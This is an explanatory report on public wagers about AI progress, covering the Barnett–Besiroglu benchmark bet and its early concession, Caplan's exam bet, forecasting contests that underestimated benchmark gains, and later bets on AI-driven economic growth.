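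Most of Marcus's examples were requests for something with the wrong number of parts, and GPT-4o tended to draw the usual number instead. Readers of Alexander's blog reported a similar problem with clocks: whatever time they asked for, the hands pointed to about ten past ten, as they do in most watch advertisements. One reader argued that GPT-4o understood such requests but had trouble drawing them. When he asked it to draw a watch in computer code instead, the watch didn't show ten past ten, but it didn't show the right time either.

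Whether the mistake comes from reading the prompt or drawing the image matters for the argument between Alexander and his critics, though it makes little difference to a user. The bet started because models mixed up which thing had which property. By the summer of 2025, GPT-4o rarely did that with short prompts, but at least one newer method that relied on CLIP, as DALL-E 2 had, still did it in 2026.

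Alexander's announcement described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus had a good case against that phrase, because the terms required success on only three of five short prompts. He had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, and he offered Alexander a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

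## Why did Barnett and Besiroglu concede a benchmark bet years before its deadline?

Barnett and Besiroglu conceded without any test, unlike Vitor, who conceded after a reader had run one. When Barnett conceded, the shorter of their two bets still had almost three years to go.

Their offer was a reply to *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. A user wrote the post in reaction to a week of new papers, including Google's announcement of a large language model called PaLM. The post forecast that AI might be extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and called on the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that supports a lot of work on AI safety, to campaign among AI researchers for limits on computing power.

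Barnett and Besiroglu thought the forecast was strongly overstated and worried that the post would push the leaders to act hastily. They published their offer on 9 April 2022. The next day the user withdrew the call for an alarm as "rash and ill-conceived" but stood by the forecast, so the two sides could still bet on it.

### The seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose either version of the bet if two of these seven milestones occurred by its deadline.

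| Milestone | What the written criteria require |
|---|---|
| MMLU | An AI scores above 80 percent on every task in the benchmark |
| MATH | An AI averages above 90 percent without using a calculator or running code |
| APPS | An AI solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level programming problems, with one try at each |
| Maths Olympiad | An AI clearly shows that it can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and has not trained on the questions |
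| Training run | A laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices |
| Dishwasher robot | A robot washes dishes in an ordinary dishwasher and puts them away, with errors in under 1 percent of tests and in less than 120 percent of a person's time |
| Tesla | Tesla reports fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles of full self-driving, including mistakes that a human prevented |

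The first three are benchmarks by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues. The sample questions below are invented but of the same general kind as the real ones.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 57 tasks on different subjects, with four possible answers to each question. A medical question might be "Which organ produces insulin: the liver, the pancreas, the kidney or the spleen?" Random guessing scores 25 percent on average. One reader of the offer gave scores of about 90 percent for experts, about 35 for ordinary people and about 45 for GPT-3.

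MATH consists of problems in the style of high-school competitions, such as "What is the last digit of 7²⁰²²?" The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 2022 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, the answer is 9. A computer program could calculate the answer without using this pattern, so the bet's terms ruled out calculators and running code.

Each APPS problem is solved by writing a program. In a hard problem, the program might have to take the positions of 200,000 houses along a road and place ten wells so that the longest walk to a well is as short as possible. Under the rules of the bet, the AI submits one program, which has to pass every test case. A program that works for most roads but fails when two houses share a position would score nothing.

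Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 version of the bet, had offered $3,000 against $1,000, but got half of that because Barnett and Besiroglu had capped their total risk at $1,000. Another reader replied that he was willing to take the 2030 bet, and asked for a clause that would cancel it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. In 2023 he congratulated himself on having taken it too, but Barnett told him that they had never finalised anything, and the reader did not pursue the matter.

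### What even odds implied

Suppose that each milestone has the same chance q of occurring and that they are independent. Barnett and Besiroglu win if none or exactly one occurs, and the chance of that is

(1 − q)⁷ + 7q(1 − q)⁶.

This equals 50 percent when q is about 23 percent, so someone who thought the 2026 bet exactly fair would give each milestone about a 23 percent chance. For the 2030 bet, where the no side's break-even probability was 25 percent, q is about 34 percent.

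The milestones were not independent, however. Better language models would help with four of them, and the prospect of better models would encourage companies to pay for the huge training run. In the next table, the average chance stays at 23 percent per milestone and only the correlation between milestones changes.

| How the milestones are related | Chance that the no side wins |
|---|---|
| Independent, 23% each | 50% |
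| Equal chances of fast progress (40% each) and slow progress (6% each) | 55% |
| A 25% chance of very fast progress (80% each), otherwise slow (4% each) | 73% |
| All seven occur or none does | 77% |

Correlation between the milestones helps the no side because the yes side needs only two of them, so when successes cluster, any beyond the second add nothing. If the milestones were either all met or all missed, each would need a 50 percent chance to make the bet fair, compared with 23 percent if they were independent.

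If only two milestones have a real chance, correlation helps the yes side instead, because it needs both and one success makes the other more likely. If the two are independent, each must have about a 71 percent chance to make the bet even (0.71² ≈ 0.50). This may be closer to how the yes side saw the bet. The user whose post had started the argument thought only MMLU and APPS were likely, and knew less about the two maths milestones.

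### Barnett's doubts in 2022

In mid-2022, Google reported that Minerva, a language model trained for maths, scored more than 50 percent on MATH. The previous record was 6.9 percent. Barnett then downloaded the problems and looked through them, which he had not done before making the bet. Many were so simple that Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations, could solve them. He also noticed that the 6.9 percent came from GPT-2, which was already an old model.

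Barnett concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at maths. One of his opponents answered that this was still a reason to expect faster progress, since existing models evidently had abilities that nobody had measured. The opponent was confident of winning even without MATH, and offered a second bet at the same odds with something harder in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he had been too careless the first time and didn't want to put effort into finding a replacement.

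Someone on the yes side of the discussion also reported winning a smaller bet on Manifold about a machine-learning model's score. The bettor had not expected to win before the end of 2022 and gave no further details.

Barnett next announced that he would probably lose. His note on the offer is dated 4 November 2022, but it links to *Updating my AI timelines*, which he published on 5 December, so the date is probably a mistake.

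Barnett's main reason was that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that such reasoning was not much harder for them than summarising a document. He had tried GPT-3 earlier, but thought he had never been good at finding the right prompts. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might raise their spending on training, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of 20.

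The following month, Barnett took the yes side against Caplan. This was a smaller change of mind than it looks. He later explained that if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date for it had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. If it meant radically transforming human life, the date had moved from about 2070 to 2047. So he could bet on an AI passing Caplan's midterms and still think a transformed world was decades away.

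### The retrospective

Barnett went through the seven milestones in a comment under the offer. He seems to have posted it early on 14 March 2023, hours before OpenAI released GPT-4, and he didn't mention the new model. He called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone who expected AI to take a long time.

He began with MMLU, where the trend pointed to scores above 90 percent within a few years. He added that 80 percent would not show much competence, since guessing already gets 25 percent. A reader disagreed because 80 percent is far above what most people score. Both overlooked the hardest part of the criteria. The AI must pass 80 percent on *every* task, and an average of 90 percent would not guarantee that.

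Barnett noted that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and calculated that another three and a half years of this would easily lose them the training-run milestone. Seven doublings would mean 128 times as much computing. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the fallback rate in the bet's terms, the cost of a run would rise about 37-fold (128 × 0.7³·⁵), so one that cost $27 million at the start would reach $1 billion. But Barnett was writing less than three years before the 2026 deadline. Over that period, the same trend would raise the cost only about 18-fold, so a run would have to cost about $56 million at the start to reach $1 billion.

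He estimated that 80 percent of the MATH problems needed only routine calculation, and concluded that a score above 90 percent required no more than basic skill at competition maths. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a model that got all the routine problems right would still have to solve more than half of the others to score above 90 percent.

On **APPS**, he had missed a flaw that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in its paper on AlphaCode, a programming system. The test cases were so weak that an incorrect program could sometimes pass them all. The bet counted a program as correct if it passed the tests, so the milestone was easier than it appeared.

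The Olympiad condition came from a separate bet between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. After a point made by Daniel Paleka, Barnett now thought Christiano might have exaggerated how hard it is to win gold, even though Christiano had competed in 2008.

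Barnett still believed they had been right about the dishwasher robot, but he wasn't sure what he had been thinking about Tesla. He had wanted a standard close to human driving, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. The standard wasn't obviously too low, though. The terms counted any intervention that stopped the car from grossly breaking a traffic law, and another reader had asked whether most people would make a risky blunder over such a distance.

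Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken the bet when the predictions were so poor. A reader suggested that many forum members who talked about imminent AGI might not really believe in it. Barnett thought few people had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were, and he admitted that he hadn't either.

### The concession and the payment

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 with an average score of 86.4 percent on MMLU, and readers began to say that the first milestone had been met. One also thought that a British government plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer would meet the $1 billion condition.

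Barnett disputed both claims. As far as he knew, OpenAI had not published GPT-4's score on each of the 57 tasks. A model that scored 90 percent on 45 tasks and 73 percent on the other 12 would also average 86.4 percent but fail the condition. The supercomputer's cost was irrelevant because the $1 billion had to be spent on training a single model. He was right about the detailed criteria, but the short version of the milestone is ambiguous enough to explain the mistake.

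In the same exchange, he wrote that he was thinking of conceding because he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". He conceded on 16 March. He thought that if he won after all, it would probably be on a technicality, which wouldn't be interesting, so he preferred to settle the matter at once. A comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, evidently also by Barnett, gives the example that researchers might stop publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet.

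Barnett made clear that he was not asking Besiroglu to follow him, and Besiroglu held out until December. No explanation from him is known.

Barnett and Besiroglu gave up little by conceding early. Winning the 2026 bet rather than losing it would have left them $1,000 better off, since they would have kept their $500 and gained another $500. Holding on was therefore worth $1,000 times their chance of winning, and in the 2030 bet it was worth $2,000 times that chance. In February 2025, traders on Manifold put the two chances at 8 percent and 2 percent. At those odds, conceding cost them about $80 on the 2026 bet and $40 on the 2030 bet, or $120 in total. Their odds may have been better in 2023, but the sums would still have been modest compared with the trouble of arguing for years about whether they had lost.

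Early payment also suited people who expected AI to become dangerous soon, and one of the two winners promised to spend his money on equipment for AI safety research. The same winner had reserved the right to reverse the settlement. That condition had no date or test and left the decision to him, so Barnett and Besiroglu could not have demanded their money back. But it shows that he, like Barnett, saw the payment as settling a result that was likely but had not yet happened.

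### Which milestones had occurred by 1 January 2026?

An AI almost certainly met the Olympiad condition in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, scoring 35 of 42 points. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal performance, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result.

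Gemini wrote its answers in ordinary language, but Christiano had based his terms on a challenge that required formal proofs that a computer can check. A user on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reported that Christiano would concede his own bet in either case. Barnett and Besiroglu had also written that the AI only needed to show clearly that it could win gold.

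Contamination is not much of a problem either. The 2025 problems were new, and the terms excluded only models that had trained on the contest's own questions. A reader commenting on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had objected that any winning model would probably have seen the questions or very similar ones before, but the terms allowed training on similar ones. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was far beyond any system. That affects how much the medal shows about progress in AI, but not whether it counts for the bet.

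The yes side needed one more milestone, and the best candidate was the MATH benchmark. AI companies published scores above 90 percent well before the deadline, although often on a sample of 500 problems instead of the full test. The no side could also have invoked a clause excluding any model trained on the test questions. In the discussion of the offer, a reader cited an experiment that changed the numbers in MATH problems, calling it significant evidence of contamination. Others were unconvinced, because problem-setters usually choose numbers that make the calculation easy, so new numbers can make a problem harder for anyone. They also pointed to a similar check on simpler maths problems, in which GPT and Claude models showed little sign of having memorised the answers.

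| Milestone | Met by 1 January 2026? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Maths Olympiad | Almost certainly | Whether proofs in ordinary language count |
| MATH | Very probably | Contamination, and scores on only part of the test |
| MMLU | Unclear | No known report of more than 80% on all 57 tasks |
| APPS | Unclear | No known result above 80% under the bet's rules |
| Training run | Unclear | No known estimate that settles the cost of a single run |
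| Dishwasher robot | Apparently not | No known demonstration with the required error rates |
| Tesla | Apparently not | No known report from Tesla that meets the condition |

A forum user who later looked back at the bet went further, writing that all the benchmark and maths milestones had been met and only the two "real world" ones were left. The user gave no scores. For MMLU and APPS, the claim is plausible if judged by average performance, but harder to support under the bet's written criteria.

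The concession was therefore probably right. If the Olympiad and MATH both count, Barnett and Besiroglu had lost the 2026 bet before its deadline, and also the 2030 bet, because the two used the same milestones. To win the 2026 bet, they would have had to get the MATH scores disqualified and show that nobody had met the conditions for MMLU, APPS or the training run. They might have managed it, since the bet had no judge and the published scores rarely match its conditions exactly, but that would have been a win on a technicality, which Barnett had said he didn't want.

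## Why did the abilities arrive sooner than the bettors expected?

Barnett later thought that existing trends in scores and computing power were reason enough not to make the benchmark bet. Caplan had relied on a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, instead of trends.

### Caplan's base rate

When Caplan announced the exam bet, he estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of their promise. He said AI could be an exception, but he doubted it.

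If that figure is right, a person who bets against every new technology wins 95 percent of the time. With even-odds bets of $500, that person gains an average of $450 per bet (0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 500). But one of Caplan's readers pointed out that such a bettor is also wrong about every technology that changes the world. The rule predicts failure every time, so it can't identify the exceptions.

The $450 figure also holds only if other people choose their bets at random. If five technologies in 100 are exceptions, and well-informed people offer to bet on four of those five but on only four of the other 95, someone who always bets against the technology wins only half of the eight bets. Barnett researched trends in AI for a living, so his willingness to put up $500 was a reason for Caplan to trust the 95 percent less.

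Caplan gave no source for the figure. The bet depended on how fast AI's marks would rise, which can't be predicted from a record of broken promises, because a technology can get an A in labour economics and still disappoint its investors.

Caplan said he wouldn't have been surprised by a rise from a C in 2023 to an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. That path starts at ChatGPT's 31 points and ends near the 60 needed for an A, a gain of about five points a year. GPT-4 scored 42 points more than ChatGPT, a gain that would have taken more than eight years at that rate.

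"Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. One failure doesn't refute a rule that should fail one time in 20. His bigger mistake was applying the rule to a question about speed when he had only one exam result.

### Extending a trend

Trends can be used to forecast how fast scores will rise, but the forecast depends on which curve the forecaster fits. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used S-shaped curves, which flatten as scores approach 100 percent. Its author guessed that the curves were more likely to be too low than too high, because the scores so far looked like straight lines. *Predictions for GPT-N* compared GPT-3 models of different sizes and concluded that bigger models would apparently not do extremely well on about ten tests. On others, such as the trivia test TriviaQA, it found steady gains. Its author warned that extending the results to much larger models was dangerous.

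Two of the benchmarks in Barnett's bet show how well the method could have worked. On an S-curve, the logarithm of the odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, rises by the same amount each year. The best score on MMLU was about 44 percent in 2021 and 67.5 percent in mid-2022:

ln(0.44 / 0.56) ≈ −0.24

ln(0.675 / 0.325) ≈ 0.73

That is a rise of 0.97. A second rise of that size would give 1.70, or a score of 85 percent, in mid-2023. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent by then.

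The same calculation gives too high a forecast for MATH. The best score rose from 6.9 percent to 50.3 percent in a year, so the S-curve gives 93 percent for mid-2023 and a straight line gives 94, but the actual figure was 69.6 percent. Before that jump, a forecast based on the trend would have been too low, because the benchmark's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger. When Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer in April 2022, the trend on MATH supported their side of the bet, although the trend on MMLU did not.

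### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Professional forecasters made the same mistake about MATH. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose research group helped create the benchmark, commissioned forecasts in 2021 through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) that progress was much faster than predicted.

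| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score on that date | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90 percent likely. They had expected scores on MATH to reach about 52 percent only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

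The contest itself may have caused part of the error, because the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would be above 50 percent even in 2026.

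Luck also played a part. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 percent on the day the contest used for its results. The record the day before was about 7 percent, so if the contest had used that day instead, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Forecasts for the following year were generally better. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares several sets with the results of June 2023. His own forecasts held up well, though he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. Forecasts on Metaculus did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. In the summer of 2022, their middle estimate for the next year was 72.5 percent. They had overlooked the possibility of combining two existing models' methods, which Steinhardt had calculated would already give 74.2 percent.

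Another contest helps compare people who know AI with people who are good at forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, about half of them subject experts and the rest *superforecasters*, people with a proven record in forecasting. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, though many of these questions had nothing to do with AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

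In their first round of forecasts on the MATH benchmark, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that scores would pass 55 percent by 2024, while the AI experts expected much more progress. Steinhardt noticed this difference and suspected that some of the experts had heard about Minerva before forecasting.

### The Metaculus tournament

MATH and MMLU are only two tests, and a larger set of questions gives a more mixed picture. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed a contest with 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had commissioned the contest in 2019.

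For each of 69 questions, Prieto checked where the outcome fell in the range that forecasters had predicted. If the forecasters had no bias, outcomes should fall above the middle of the range about as often as below it. He found no sign of bias across all the questions together, but the result changed when he separated them by type.

- **Benchmark scores** rose faster than forecasters expected.
- **Computing power** grew more slowly than they expected.
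- **Research papers** in various branches of AI were fewer than they expected.
- **Economic measures**, such as the value of technology companies, came out slightly below the forecasts, but the difference could be chance.

When forecasters expected too much, they tended to miss by a lot. The outcome was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of their range than anywhere else in its lower half. The forecasters were also not very accurate overall, since about 30 percent of their forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

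Prieto acknowledged that some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. The computing questions, for example, included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. But all three bets in this report used something like a benchmark, an exam or a list of prompts that a model could try repeatedly, and the Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on questions of that type. A 2021 analysis of 64 other AI questions had found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, so nobody could have relied on a general rule that AI advances faster than forecast.

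### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By 2025, one group of forecasters had become quite good at predicting benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, though usually not much, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

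| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
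| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Three times too high |

People could also give a range that they thought was 80 percent likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of these ranges contained it. For revenue, only 58 percent did.

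The two large underestimates had different causes. On Cybench, some forecasters relied on their sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high cybersecurity scores. On revenue, many extended a trend, assuming revenue would double or triple each year, but started from an outdated figure. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

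These forecasters may have done well because they already expected fast progress and only had to predict one year ahead. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at predicting the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

Other experts' forecasts were still much too low in late 2025. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The panel had 339 experts at its launch that November. Their median forecast for the best score was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Almost immediately after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

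The forecast error sounds worse than it is, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report noted that when the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast for 2026 was therefore too low by about three problems. But the experts presumably knew that scores could move in large steps, and their forecast for 2030 still amounted to only five solved problems.

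### When the yes side expected too much

The people who expected fast progress also made bad forecasts. One forecast from 2020, which Vitor cited against Alexander, was that models like GPT-3 would have 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, roughly 570 times as many as GPT-3 had.

Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as a model like GPT-3. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users a similar question, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, which resolved as "yes" in March 2022, before Vitor complained. But that question allowed any design, and GPT-3 is a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every word. Other designs use only a few of their parameters at a time, so they can have an enormous total without needing nearly as much computing power. Vitor was right in substance, because when Metaculus asked about a dense model of that size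 before 2026, forecasters gave it only a 15 percent chance.

Alexander had extrapolated from the growth in parameter counts, which had looked like a reliable trend, but adding parameters was only one way to improve models. In May 2022, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that dense models would stop growing, because new research showed that the largest ones needed more training data rather than more parameters. Models could therefore keep improving without getting anywhere near 100 trillion parameters.

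Gwern, who later judged the image bet, expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and he now calls that expectation his most important wrong prediction. He had followed the technical trends closely, but he couldn't predict from them how companies would react to a popular product.

The clearest failure of a yes forecast was in the image bet, where Surge AI ruled that no model had won by the end of 2023. Astral Codex Ten reports that prediction markets had put the chance of yes at 62 percent. Such a forecast should fail 38 times in 100, so the markets' miss was not a serious one. The miss on Metaculus is harder to excuse because the forecast there was 90 percent.

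Metaculus was generally a careful forecaster. The image question was one of 50, on all kinds of subjects, in a contest that about 3,300 people entered. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that Metaculus did better overall than 99.5 percent of the entrants.

Alexander's premature claim of victory may have encouraged optimism about AI progress, and such optimism can also lead people to see progress before it has happened. When he made the claim on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the result matched "the general finding that AI progress is faster than expected".

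### Base rates, trends, easy tests or jumps?

Easy tests explain only some of the bettors' surprise. Barnett overestimated the difficulty of the MATH problems, which he hadn't read before betting on them. But Caplan wrote his own exams and knew what an A required, so misjudging their difficulty doesn't explain his surprise. Marcus thinks Alexander's prompts didn't test compositionality properly, but models still took three years to pass them, much longer than Alexander had first guessed.

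Abrupt jumps in scores explain the largest error, the one on MATH. Scores can jump even when ability improves steadily. Suppose, as an illustration, that a problem takes ten steps and a model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 77 percent of the time, it solves 7 percent of the problems (0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.07). At 93 percent per step, it solves 48 percent. A model can therefore score very low on such a test shortly before it can solve half the problems, so a low score is a poor reason to expect slow progress.

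Forecasters can also overreact to a sudden jump in scores. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent to about 25 percent. According to Epoch AI, forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 percent too low, and later ones were about 10 percent too high.

GPT-4's jump from a D to an A seemed sudden partly because OpenAI had the model before the public could see it. A participant in the 2022 tournament with experts and superforecasters commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that he skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score. That tournament ended in October 2022, so GPT-4 had already been tested about three months before Caplan bet against Barnett. Caplan based his six-year prediction on a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. Imagen also existed before the image bet was made.

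Jumps can't be the general explanation, though. Prieto checked the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament and found none where a paper had overturned the record just before the deadline. MMLU scores rose steadily enough for a simple curve to predict GPT-4's result within two points, but Hypermind's forecasters still missed twice. The best-supported explanation for errors like these, and for Barnett and Besiroglu's on MMLU, is that the forecasters ignored the trend. For MATH, the evidence favours a jump on a test that was easier than it looked. Caplan's base rate explains his initial doubts about AI, but he would have lost far less confidence in March 2023 if he hadn't also assumed that marks would rise by about five points a year.

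## What does an early loss show about AI, and what does it not show?

Counting only the bets that have already ended makes AI seem to improve faster than it does. A bet that an AI will do something by a certain date can normally end early only if the AI does it. Suppose people make 100 such bets, each with a six-year deadline, and AI gains 50 of the abilities at an even rate over the six years. After one year, about eight bets have ended (50/6 ≈ 8.3), and the yes side has won all of them. After three years, the yes side has won 25 out of 25, although the no side will win 50 of the 100 bets at the deadline.

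The yes side would have a perfect early record even if AI improved slowly. If only 12 of the 100 abilities ever arrived, the yes side would win about two bets in the first year and lose none. Judging how fast AI is improving also requires counting the bets that are still open.

Someone who relied on announcements and newspapers would also have been wrong about which bets ended early. In September 2022 they would have counted the image bet, because of a claim that Alexander soon withdrew. In April 2023 they would have counted the exam bet, which still has no known result. Only Barnett and Besiroglu's bet ended early, and that was because they conceded.

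### How much should one result change a belief?

An early result can still be strong evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the belief is true / chance of the result if it is false).

To use invented numbers, the chance of an A within three months of the bet might be 20 percent if AI is progressing fast and 2 percent if progress is slow. GPT-4's first A would then be ten times as likely under fast progress, so a person who had thought fast and slow progress equally likely should now give odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 percent (10/11), for fast progress.

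| Belief in fast progress before the A | Belief after the A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 9% |

Caplan started from the view that at least 95 percent of new technologies disappoint. If he had therefore given fast progress a 5 percent chance, he should still have thought slow progress more likely after the A. Instead, he came to give Barnett an 85 to 90 percent chance of winning. To move that far from 5 percent, he would have needed a result about 130 times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, and one midterm is unlikely to be such strong evidence. He probably never held the 95 percent figure very firmly as a forecast about exams.

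The second A is weaker evidence of fast progress than the first, because the same model earned both. If a model that has just earned one A has an 80 percent chance of another when progress is fast and a 60 percent chance when it is slow, the second A raises the probability of fast progress only from 91 percent to 93 percent.

The calculation also holds only if the person was following this particular bet from the start. He might instead hear only that at least one of 20 independent bets like it has had an early success. The chance of that is about 99 percent under fast progress (1 − 0.8²⁰) and 33 percent under slow progress (1 − 0.98²⁰). The news is then only about three times as likely under fast progress, so it raises the probability of fast progress from 50 percent to about 75 percent instead of 91.

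### From exams to the economy

Caplan and Barnett were arguing about more than midterms, and a change in someone's beliefs about AI's exam results should change their beliefs about the economy by a smaller amount. Suppose the chance of explosive economic growth is 10 percent if AI's marks rise fast and 2 percent if they rise slowly. Someone who goes from 50 to 91 percent confident that marks will rise fast should then raise their estimate of the chance of explosive growth only from 6 percent to about 9 percent.

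After GPT-4 earned A's, Caplan told the Guardian that he had rethought his view of the model, but that even impressive technologies usually take a long time to have large economic effects. The first telephones date from the 1870s, but he said it took about 80 years before people could reliably call Europe. He also remembered several years when the backspace key didn't work in email. He thought it would be "almost unprecedented" if GPT transformed the economy within a few years.

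Caplan has since made two bets on that opinion. In the first, from July 2023, he bet Barnett that world output would not grow by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043. They set the stakes in shares of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right.

Barnett argued that if AI can replace human labour, the number of workers can grow very fast, and some of those workers will improve AI further. It takes decades to raise and train a person, while a company can build computers quickly and copy software cheaply. Caplan answered that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that the political ones are the worst. He asked how output could "more than double in a year" when it can take a decade to get building permits. Barnett needs growth of only 30 percent, however. A reader added that countries that kept their restrictions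 might fall behind those that dropped them.

The other bet is with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy dramatically but can't say whether for better or worse, so he wins if output either quadruples or halves. Caplan judges the result himself, and has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as output from AI-run factories in space. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

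Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a third, much larger bet, which the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho made in August with the philosopher William MacAskill and two others.

| | Caplan and Barnett | Caplan and Karnofsky | Moll's group and MacAskill's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fast side needs | World output more than 30% above its previous peak in any one year | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | US output per person up at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak |
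| Deadline | 1 January 2043 | End of 2044 | End of 2033 |
| Fast side's stake | $500 in shares | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| No side's stake | $2,000 in shares | $5,000 | $240,000 |
| Fast side's break-even probability | 20% | 17% | 20% |

Two people who both expect AI to transform the economy can get opposite results from their bets. Barnett needs one year of extraordinary growth, while Karnofsky can win with many good years. If output grew by 7.2 percent a year for 20 years, it would quadruple (1.072²⁰ ≈ 4), so Karnofsky would win and Barnett would lose. With one year of 31 percent growth and 19 years of 3 percent, output would only slightly more than double, and the results would be reversed.

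Given the break-even figures, Barnett can think he has a 70 percent chance of losing and still find the bet attractive. So if Caplan, the sceptic, wins in 2043, that will be weak evidence that Barnett's view was unreasonable.

The case for linking AI's abilities to economic growth is serious. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which world output grows by 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, even after allowing for cautious investors and workers who are slow to change jobs. That rate is too low for Barnett to win, but it would quadruple output in about 12 years. Epoch AI accepts that the model leaves out important parts of the economy. The simulations also start from tasks that AI has already taken over at work, which an A on a midterm doesn't show.

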